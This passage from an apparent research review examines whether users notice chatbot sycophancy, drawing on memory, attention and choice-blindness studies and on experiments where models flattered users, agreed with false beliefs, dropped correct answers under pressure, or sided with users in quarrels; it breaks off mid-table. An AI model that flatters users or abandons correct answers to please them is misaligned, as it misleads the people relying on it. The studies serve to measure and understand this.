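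These were all spoken conversations between people. The closest tests suggest that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't leave a stronger memory. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026), 163 healthy volunteers received bad news in a simulated consultation. Some saw a human doctor, in person or by video. Others used a text chatbot or an avatar that they believed was an AI doctor but that a person secretly controlled. On open questions, the chatbot group recalled 39% of the information and the in-person group 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. On closed questions, the chatbot group scored 86%, significantly below the video group (96%) and the avatar group (94%).

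*The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which older adults matched abstract picture cards to places on a grid. They followed spoken descriptions from a supposed human in half of the trials and from a supposed computer in the other half. An hour later, they recalled the descriptions less accurately if they believed a computer had given them. Their partner was always a computer, but it used a natural voice for the "human" and a synthetic one for the "computer", so the voice may explain the result better than people's beliefs about their partner.

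Both experiments tested memory for facts and descriptions, not memory of how a partner's opinion had changed. No published experiment appears to have tested what people remember after a long session with a chatbot.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Source memory is memory for who said or wrote something, rather than for the content. According to the leading theory, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as the sound of a voice, the setting, or the effort of thinking something up, rather than from a stored label. A face-to-face conversation provides many such clues, but in a chat window both sides' words are text on the same screen, and the user may have asked the chatbot to rewrite hers.

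Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well 184 people remembered what they had produced with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1-mini. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with the chatbot. For ideas from the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could only delete from it, so that the idea came from its output.

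About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and how sure they were.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 92% | 85 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |
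| User | AI | 64% | 80 |
| AI | User | 38% | 80 |

With only two possible answers, guessing would have been right about half the time. People did worse than that when they had written the sentence themselves but taken the idea from the chatbot, because they usually claimed the idea as their own. They probably remembered writing the sentence and assumed the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model suggests that people remembered the idea's source for only about 39% of the items they recognised and guessed for the rest.

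In the two mixed arrangements, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. When asked at the end how well they had done, they overestimated their accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

This could lead a user to count her own opinion twice. Suppose the café owner thinks of holding wine tastings and asks the chatbot to write up the idea. A week later she finds the text and thinks the chatbot also came up with the idea independently, when it only wrote up hers. She could also make the opposite mistake. If the chatbot suggests the tastings and she puts them into her business plan in her own words, she may later remember the idea as hers, ask the chatbot to review it, and feel encouraged when it approves its own suggestion.

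Zindulka and colleagues didn't test either situation, and people may remember the source of an idea better when it matters to them. The contrast with the 96% accuracy in the group conversations also doesn't show how much of the confusion comes from using a chatbot, because the participants in those conversations took the test after 20 minutes rather than six days and had talked to partners they could see and hear.

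### Attention over a long session

Users can't remember something they never noticed. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators missing signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer step round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many monotonous monitoring tasks.

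A chatbot session is a poor match for Mackworth's clock test. The user writes as well as reads and chooses the topic, so she is less likely to get bored. She also doesn't have a specific signal to watch for, like the clock's double jump, and usually doesn't know that she should be watching for anything.

Research on automation is closer to her situation. People who supervise a dependable machine, such as an autopilot, tend to check it less carefully, which is called automation complacency. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. The café owner is busy thinking about the lease, the menu and the opening date, and the chatbot has been right about the licensing rules, so she has little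 reason to think about its manner as well.

The chess players in Brown-Schmidt and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how much divided attention can reduce recall. They sat as close to the speakers as the speakers sat to each other, but remembered about half as much as the people being addressed. They must have remembered less partly because nobody was talking to them, so a user who skims replies while doing other work would probably remember more than they did.

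Closer attention might not be enough, either. An operator who looks at the right dial can see that something is wrong, but a user can read every reply carefully and find nothing false, because the change only shows when she compares a late reply with an early one.

### A disputed experiment on slow change

The experiment that seems to resemble chatbot drift most closely is no longer sound evidence. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four studies in which people monitored others' honesty. In the first, 76 participants looked at photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

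The jars in the main phase always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, they rose by 40 cents a round until they reached about $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had risen gradually, and argued that this was partly because people hadn't noticed the rise.

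Bazerman no longer stands by these claims. He wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data for their joint papers, that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

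Even a successful replication would have left some doubt about whether approvers noticed the inflation, because the payments gave them a reason to approve estimates they knew were too high. An approver earned 4% of each estimate approved, or 56 cents for one of $14. Each approved estimate had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if it was too far off, so approving such an estimate cost 50 cents on average. Someone who noticed that the estimate was inflated could still expect to gain slightly by approving it.

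Research on vision offers better evidence that people can miss slow changes, because it doesn't depend on the disputed data. Gino and Bazerman cite work by the psychologist Daniel Simons (2000), which found that people often fail to see gradual changes happening in front of them. But a change in a picture is very different from a change in someone's judgement, so it is plausible but unproven that people overlook a gradual decline in honesty.

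### Choice blindness

Another set of experiments tests whether people notice a sudden change to something they have just said or chosen. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then handed them the photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% still counted as undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

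Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9, then read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted.

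Participants corrected 41% of the reversals at once, or 47% counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had just said. Participants more often noticed changes to opinions they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better than others at noticing reversals.

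Almost nobody who did notice suspected the survey. They thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. A chatbot user could make the same mistake. In the debugging study, some students attributed a difference between two chatbots to the phrasing of their own messages. If the café owner feels that the chatbot's earlier replies expressed more concern about the rent, she may conclude that she misunderstood them.

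A recent experiment suggests that people notice more than they report at the time. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs in each of 30 trials. In 8 of the trials, the researchers then showed participants the other photograph as if it were their choice. Participants mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. The researchers later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Across both kinds of report, participants identified 92% of the swaps. Their d′ on the sheet, a measure of how well they distinguished swapped pairs from the others, was about 2.7, far above the zero expected from guessing.

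Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, but afterwards they identified about as many as everyone else did. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. People who had reported only some of the swaps most often stayed silent about the others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

Participants who picked out the swaps afterwards may not have noticed them at the time, because once they knew about the trick they could have worked out where it had happened. Two other findings are stronger evidence that they noticed. Before hearing about the trick, 30 of the 41 said that some of the photographs weren't the ones they had chosen. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also grew larger after a swap, even in trials where they said nothing. In a second experiment with faces, Grassi and colleagues again found that participants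 noticed swaps without reporting them.

The newer study shows that silence is weak evidence of not noticing, though it doesn't overturn the moral survey. In that survey, Hall and colleagues also questioned people afterwards, with increasingly direct hints, and the detection rate rose only from 41% to 47%. Participants in the newer study had eight chances to notice, with five seconds to look at each photograph before explaining it, and only 24% spoke up at the first swap. A chatbot user may feel that a reply is oddly generous and carry on without saying so, so an experiment that counts only spontaneous complaints will probably underestimate how many users notice sycophancy.

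A chatbot's gradual drift toward agreement could be harder to notice than any of these swaps, which replaced one choice with another in a single step. The swaps also altered the record of the participant's own choice, whereas drift is a change in someone else's opinion, which people have less reason to remember.

### A conversation that can be reread

Chatbot users can scroll back through a conversation, which no participant in the conversation experiments could do. The café owner could compare the first assessment of the rent with the latest one and see that the warning had softened. She could also check who first mentioned the wine tastings. She would still have to judge whether the new facts justified the milder verdict, but she wouldn't have to rely on her memory of the old one.

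A chatbot user needs a reason to reread the transcript, and agreeable replies seldom give her one. She also has to find the right passage among dozens of long messages, or in an earlier conversation if she has since started a new one. The transcript may even weaken her memory if she makes less effort to remember what she can look up. In the one-week study, the people who wrote notes remembered more than their partners, but they had to go back over the conversation to write them. A chatbot user gets a complete record without doing this.

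In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026), an independent researcher, asserts that people who work with chatbots rarely examine the raw transcript, but he gives no data on how often they do. He describes two cases from his own sessions. In one, during a frustrating coding session, he wrote that he would reconnect his code to a larger framework in the future but needed to escape the problem today. The chatbot said this was the right call but then reversed his plan by listing reconnecting the code later among the things to give up.

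This resembles the moral survey, except that the chatbot made the reversal by mistake and left the original statement visible a few lines above. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. But he had noticed it himself, so the case shows that such reversals occur in real sessions, not how often users miss them.

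## Surveys and experiments on what makes a chatbot seem honest

A user who doesn't reread the transcript has to judge a chatbot by how its replies come across. She may go by how sure it sounds, how much it explains, whether it cites sources, how friendly it is, or whether it agrees with her. Researchers have tested these cues by changing one or two at a time and asking people how much they trust the chatbot. Surveys measure what people believe about chatbots before a conversation begins.

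### What people believe about chatbots

Americans now use chatbots for purposes where honesty matters. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 13% said they got news from chatbots, while one in ten said they used them for emotional support. That August, Pew reported that 34% use them for health-related reasons.

Many of these users are wary. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), another Pew report, found that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. In a May 2026 Elon University poll, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. In a CNN poll covered by Good Morning America in June 2026, 69% of Americans said they trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for users.

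These answers show that people are generally wary of chatbots, but not whether they notice problems in their own conversations, because none of the polls compared the answers with those conversations. People who say they sometimes encounter inaccurate information can count only the errors they recognised. Those who felt manipulated may have been thinking of flattery, advertising or a chatbot that kept the conversation going. Someone can also distrust the company that makes a chatbot and still believe what the chatbot tells her about her marriage.

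People also report difficulty judging information in general. In a survey by AP-NORC (2026) and the nonprofit USAFacts, 62% of US adults said it was easy to tell fact from opinion, but only 37% said it was easy to know whether information was true.

### What people ask for

When people describe the chatbot they want, they mention truthfulness most often. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had imagined telling an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and the next most common value, a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness, in 23%. About 18% of respondents objected to chatbots that are biased or try to influence their users.

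People meant different things by truth. Most used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the chatbot to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted expert consensus with sources, and a few wanted unpopular facts. Many asked it to admit when it was unsure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted honesty as a separate value, which only 9% of respondents mentioned. Most people who asked for truth therefore seem to have been thinking of correct answers rather than a chatbot that reports its evidence faithfully. Truth and honesty were not sharply separated categories, though, because two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately.

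A stated preference like this shows what people think matters in chatbots generally. The answers averaged 40 words, so they record first thoughts. They don't show whether people can recognise a truthful reply, or whether they still want one when it is unwelcome. For example, a writer who asks for both accuracy and kindness may not know which she prefers until a chatbot tells her that her novel is dull.

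### Confident wording and long explanations

People treat confident wording as a sign that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had given to exam and trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

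Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3 if the ratings follow bell curves. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75–78% of the time, a d′ of about 1. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

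In further experiments with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They spread the three wordings evenly over the questions, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to sound confident. Participants still judged confident-sounding answers much more likely to be correct.

Participants also gave higher estimates to answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, they gave the right answer a higher estimate than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. That difference was too small to show that long explanations made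 their judgments worse.

Wording that expresses confidence or doubt can be useful if it matches the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't answer more exam questions correctly themselves, probably because recognising a doubtful answer didn't give them a better one.

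This matters for honesty because a chatbot that writes "I am sure" about an answer to which it assigns a 40% probability is claiming more than its evidence supports, even if the answer turns out to be right. Participants could not tell this from the text. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better. But people's tendency to believe confident or long answers is less likely to have changed, since it doesn't depend on the model.

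### Citations

Some participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study wanted a chatbot to "always cite its sources". Users can check a citation by opening the source and seeing whether it supports the claim, which they can't do with confident wording.

But a citation can also persuade someone who never opens it. In an experiment Yifan Ding and colleagues published in 2025, people asked a commercial chatbot questions and saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

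Citations are also of little use against social sycophancy. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to walk out of an argument with his sister could cite research on family conflict. The citation might make its approval look better supported without showing that the research applies to him.

### Warmth

Friendliness affects how much people trust an AI system, even though it isn't evidence that the system's answers are correct. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged AI systems, like other people, largely by their warmth and competence. It reports that warmth had the stronger influence on trust and nudged people to accept an AI system's answers when they were uncertain.

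Users seldom mention the influence of a chatbot's warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment on searching for information with chatbots in which only 7 of about 200 participants mentioned warmth in their written comments. Three counted it in the chatbot's favor and four counted it against the chatbot. One of the four complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The other participants may have been unaffected by warmth, or affected without realizing it.

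Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that friendly chatbots may be less accurate than others. They rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then compared each trained model with the original on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

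The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew when the question came with personal details or a mistaken opinion:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
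| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

In one example, a user writes that she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her gently, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Sad or mistaken users would probably find the warm reply kinder, but they are also the users it is most likely to mislead.

The training doesn't seem to have damaged the models' knowledge. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the loss of accuracy came from something about the warm style rather than from the extra training itself. But the warm replies contained validating language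 as well as friendly words, so it is hard to say how much friendliness alone contributed.

A developer or a user can also make a model warmer through its instructions. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives results for two models that received a warm system prompt instead of warm training. These models also made more errors, though less consistently across tasks than the models trained to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

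These experiments measured the models' answers, not users' trust, so the evidence that warmth raises trust comes from other studies with other chatbots. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a company can train a newer one to be both warm and accurate. A user comparing two products therefore can't assume the colder one is more accurate. She can conclude only that a sympathetic tone is no reason to believe an answer, especially when she has just told the chatbot what she hopes to hear.

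### Compliments and a change of position

Compliments and agreement often come together but affect people differently. Sun and Wang (2026) separated them in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, an experiment in which 224 Americans each discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The conversations averaged about six minutes. All the chatbots drew on the same information and began with a neutral overview of benefits and concerns, then asked for the user's opinion.

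Depending on the system prompt, the chatbot then either took the user's side ("adaptive") or kept giving both sides ("consistent"). If a user liked self-driving cars, the adaptive chatbots emphasised the benefits and played down the concerns, and if the user was sceptical, they talked only about limitations and risks. Half of each kind praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half kept a neutral, professional tone.

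Afterwards, participants rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or as if it were pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to score perceived authenticity from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Chatbot took the user's side | Chatbot kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the chatbot seem less authentic when it paid compliments, but more authentic when it kept a neutral tone. Of the four chatbots, the neutral one that took the user's side scored highest, even though it left out half of the evidence without saying so. The neutral chatbot that presented both sides scored 3.71, slightly higher than the one that complimented users and agreed with them.

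A likely explanation is that people grow suspicious when a chatbot pleases them in several ways at once. If it calls a user's worry about safety wise and then agrees with everything she says, she may question its motives. But she may think the evidence supports her view if the chatbot discusses only the safety problems, in a matter-of-fact tone.

Sun and Wang's statistical analysis linked these differences in authenticity to trust. Quiet agreement went with higher trust and flattering agreement with lower trust. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot's behaviour and measured how authentic it seemed, so something else about the participants could have affected both their authenticity ratings and their trust. The differences in authenticity are also modest. Each average in the table has a standard error of about 0.2, and the overall pattern was statistically significant by a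 fairly small margin (p = 0.033).

Although compliments could count against a chatbot, they also made it feel more like a person (4.10, compared with 3.56 for the neutral tone), and this too was associated with higher trust. When a chatbot took the user's side, people felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws in its replies than when it kept raising both sides. Users may therefore find a balanced chatbot more annoying, even though it gives them more of the evidence.

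In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that agreement in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. The authenticity scores fit that idea, though they measure impressions rather than detection. Two other results suggest that participants were only slightly aware of how their chatbot was behaving. On a 7-point scale of how warm and complimentary the chatbot was, participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. Asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, people with an adaptive chatbot averaged 4.58 and people with a consistent one 4.01. So people often thought a chatbot was moving towards their view when it had been instructed to stay balanced.

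### More accurate under pressure, but less liked

Sun and Wang's topic has no right answer, so their ratings can't show whether people trust the more accurate chatbot. Naveed and Fain tested accuracy and approval separately, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told the mildly sycophantic version to support the user and criticise only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

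The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests. In TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. In another test, the chatbot received each side of the same quarrel in a separate conversation.

| Version | Correct on exam questions, without pressure | Correct on TruthfulQA, after pressure | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault |
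|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four did about equally well on exam questions when nobody challenged their answers, so they had much the same knowledge. They differed in whether they kept their answers when challenged.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people trusted the objective version less than the default one (3.73 compared with 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 compared with 4.41). They also found it less respectful than any of the other three. The strongly sycophantic version had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under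 pressure, but its ratings for trust, respect and satisfaction didn't differ significantly from the default version's.

The ratings show that users can't rely on their own satisfaction to find the version that better defends correct answers under pressure. They don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy and ratings were measured on different tasks, and nobody in the discussions saw the objective version defend a correct answer against pressure. Whether a four-day week should become standard is partly a matter of values. The instructions also changed the chatbot's manner along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

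Participants' confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default version, although the difference was no longer clearly significant after correction for the number of tests. Without correct answers to compare the opinions against, it is impossible to tell whether the loss of confidence was justified. But a chatbot that never lowers users' confidence probably isn't telling them when they are wrong, and users may think less of one that does.

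In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default. According to an automated grader, the extra revision did not make their emails measurably better, at least on a task this easy.

A chatbot's praise is a particularly poor guide to the quality of a user's own work. Naveed and Fain also gave the four versions the same arguments, poems and mathematical work with and without a comment from the user. When the user wrote that she really liked the piece, the default version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. When she wrote that she really disliked it, the feedback became more positive in only 2.2%. Even with the objective version, the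 figures were 65.2% and 7.1%. A user who wants an honest opinion of her work therefore has good reason not to mention her own.

But more flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval. Users didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with them so often. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, also found little evidence that users' choices would push companies toward more distorting forms of sycophancy.

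### What agreement is worth, and a trial that could show whether people know it

The length, warmth and praise in a reply can change while the answer stays the same, so users can't judge from them whether the answer is right. Warmth and praise can also mislead, because a chatbot may show more of both to a user who is mistaken. Confident wording helps only if the developer has matched it to the model's real confidence, and users must open a citation to benefit from it.

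Agreement is harder to classify, because its value depends on how often the chatbot also agrees with wrong answers. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a registered trial, tests whether people correctly account for this.

In the planned study, 800 American adults will answer multiple-choice questions, either on mathematics and English usage or on facts about US demographic groups that people often get wrong. After each of 30 answers, they will see an AI response that agrees or disagrees with them. The AI will agree with 75% of their right answers. It will also agree with 45% of wrong answers for half the participants and 25% for the other half. It will be about equally accurate in both groups, because in the less agreeable group it will more often give a different wrong answer.

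Suppose a participant gets half of the questions right. If the AI agrees with 25% of her wrong answers, its agreement should raise her confidence in an answer from 50% to 75%. If it agrees with 45% of them, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 62.5%. But she would have trouble telling which kind of AI she has. Over 30 questions, the more agreeable AI would agree with her about 18 times and the other about 15 times, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

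Participants earn money for accurate estimates of whether the AI is right, which gives them a reason to report what they believe. They also rate each response from zero to five stars, half of them after learning the correct answer and half before. Comparing the two groups could show why people rate agreement highly, a question Naveed and Fain had to leave open. If people do so only while they don't know the answer, they are probably mistaking agreement for accuracy. If they still prefer a response that agreed with them after learning that both were wrong, they must like agreement for its own sake.

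The researchers planned to collect the data in May 2026, but they don't appear to have published any results by early December. In their registration, they reported a pilot in which the smallest effect on ratings was 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but they didn't say whether people favored or disliked agreement.

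## Experiments on whether users notice sycophancy in a single session

Most users never see the correct answer after a chatbot agrees with them, so they have to recognise sycophancy from the conversation itself. Several experiments have recorded how people responded to a chatbot that the researchers knew was sycophantic. In most, people trusted or liked it about as much as a franker one, or more, but in a few they reacted against it.

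### Two chatbots and two broken programs

The most direct test is *Invisible Saboteurs*, the debugging study by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues. Its 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. They had 10–15 minutes to repair each of two programs, one that trained a model to predict who earns a high income and one that did the same for wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Participants used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a franker chatbot for the other.

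The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ only when a user was mistaken, so they produced each reply in two steps:

1. A copy of GPT-4.1 that had the solutions read the user's message and listed any misconceptions in it.
2. The chatbot wrote its reply using that list, the earlier conversation and the program's code.

Both chatbots received the list, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to support the user's beliefs. The other had no extra instructions, and having the list led it to correct the mistakes. Suppose a student's model is too complex and has memorised its training examples, but the student asks how to fix underfitting, which means that the model is too simple to capture the patterns in the data. The sycophantic chatbot would help the student make the model even more complex, while the other would explain that it is already too complex. If the student only asked what a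 setting does, both would explain the setting.

Before the experiment, the researchers tried both chatbots on 160 questions and had GPT-4o compare the replies without telling it which chatbot wrote which. When a question contained a misconception, GPT-4o rated the sycophantic reply more validating 90% of the time and more accurate only 23% of the time. On the other questions, the chatbots showed no significant difference in validation or accuracy. A human expert who compared a small sample of the replies mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but on questions without a misconception, the expert found the sycophantic reply more validating 63% of the time and the other reply more validating 3% of the time. The chatbots therefore probably differed a little on all questions, which should have made it easier for participants to tell them apart.

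With the franker chatbot, participants closed an average of 49% of the gap between the broken model's performance and that of a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed only 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally often, but they spent more of their time following bad advice from the sycophantic one.

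Even so, participants rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When interviewers asked, only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, saying that one chatbot had been more agreeable, had reinforced their ideas or had offered fewer alternatives. Five others mentioned unrelated differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations.

Participants were partly aware of what had happened, though. They rated the franker chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and felt more engaged and more successful when using it. But many attributed the difference to their own behaviour. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even one of the seven who noticed was unsure, saying that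 the franker chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes but that this might have been because of how they had phrased their messages.

These were reasonable guesses. Each participant had used the two chatbots on different programs and asked them different questions, so the replies could have differed for several reasons. The human expert, however, had seen both chatbots answer the same question.

Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so few participants the true rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The count also depends on how the interviewers asked. They didn't tell participants that the chatbots differed, which avoided suggesting the idea to them but may have missed people with only a vague impression. Many participants first said they had noticed nothing, then listed some differences when pressed. The categories also overlap. One of the five whose answer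 didn't count as related to sycophancy mentioned tone, but also said that the franker chatbot focused more on "the truth and reality".

Knowing about sycophancy seems to have done little to help students notice it. When interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday life, 12 students described them giving inconsistent answers in order to agree with the user. Only four of those 12 were among the seven who noticed sycophancy in the experiment. One of the others said they had been so absorbed in the task that the two chatbots seemed the same.

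### Advice about a quarrel

The students could see whether their program was working better, but people who ask for advice about a quarrel get no such feedback. Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects these people in three experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, with 2,405 participants in all. The live-chat experiment described earlier is one of the three.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an internet forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a single AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live, eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o. Participants in all three then rated, on 7-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for example by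 apologising. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average ratings compared with the other version.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
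| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply.

People in the live chat trusted the sycophantic version's capability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but didn't reduce its effect on how they judged the dispute.

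Cheng and colleagues report in a preprint that, in free-form comments, 7% of participants called the sycophantic version objective and 8% called the other version objective. These similar figures are weak evidence that the two seemed equally objective, because more than nine in ten people didn't mention objectivity. A direct question might have revealed a difference.

In the experiment that varied the supposed source, the researchers asked people to rate how objective the adviser was. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. This would be expected if people are influenced most when they don't notice the slant. But people gave the rating after the reply, so they may instead have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

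None of the three experiments directly tested whether participants noticed sycophancy. Each participant saw only one version, and the main questions were about trust and quality, not about whether the AI would have sided with any user.

In the live chat, trusting the sycophantic version more could have been sensible, because the other version condemned users whatever they had done. Users who had behaved well had good reason to distrust it. The higher trust is harder to justify in the imagined disputes, where forum readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong and participants still rated the sycophantic reply as more trustworthy. The researchers had no neutral version for comparison. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a chatbot can encourage users in a quarrel simply by not objecting.

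### Political opinions and the appearance of bias

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked people more directly about bias. Their three experiments involved 3,285 participants, who had short conversations about divisive political issues. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, a news report on the preprint, gives the details of each:

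| Participants | Topic | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration or universal healthcare | GPT-5 |
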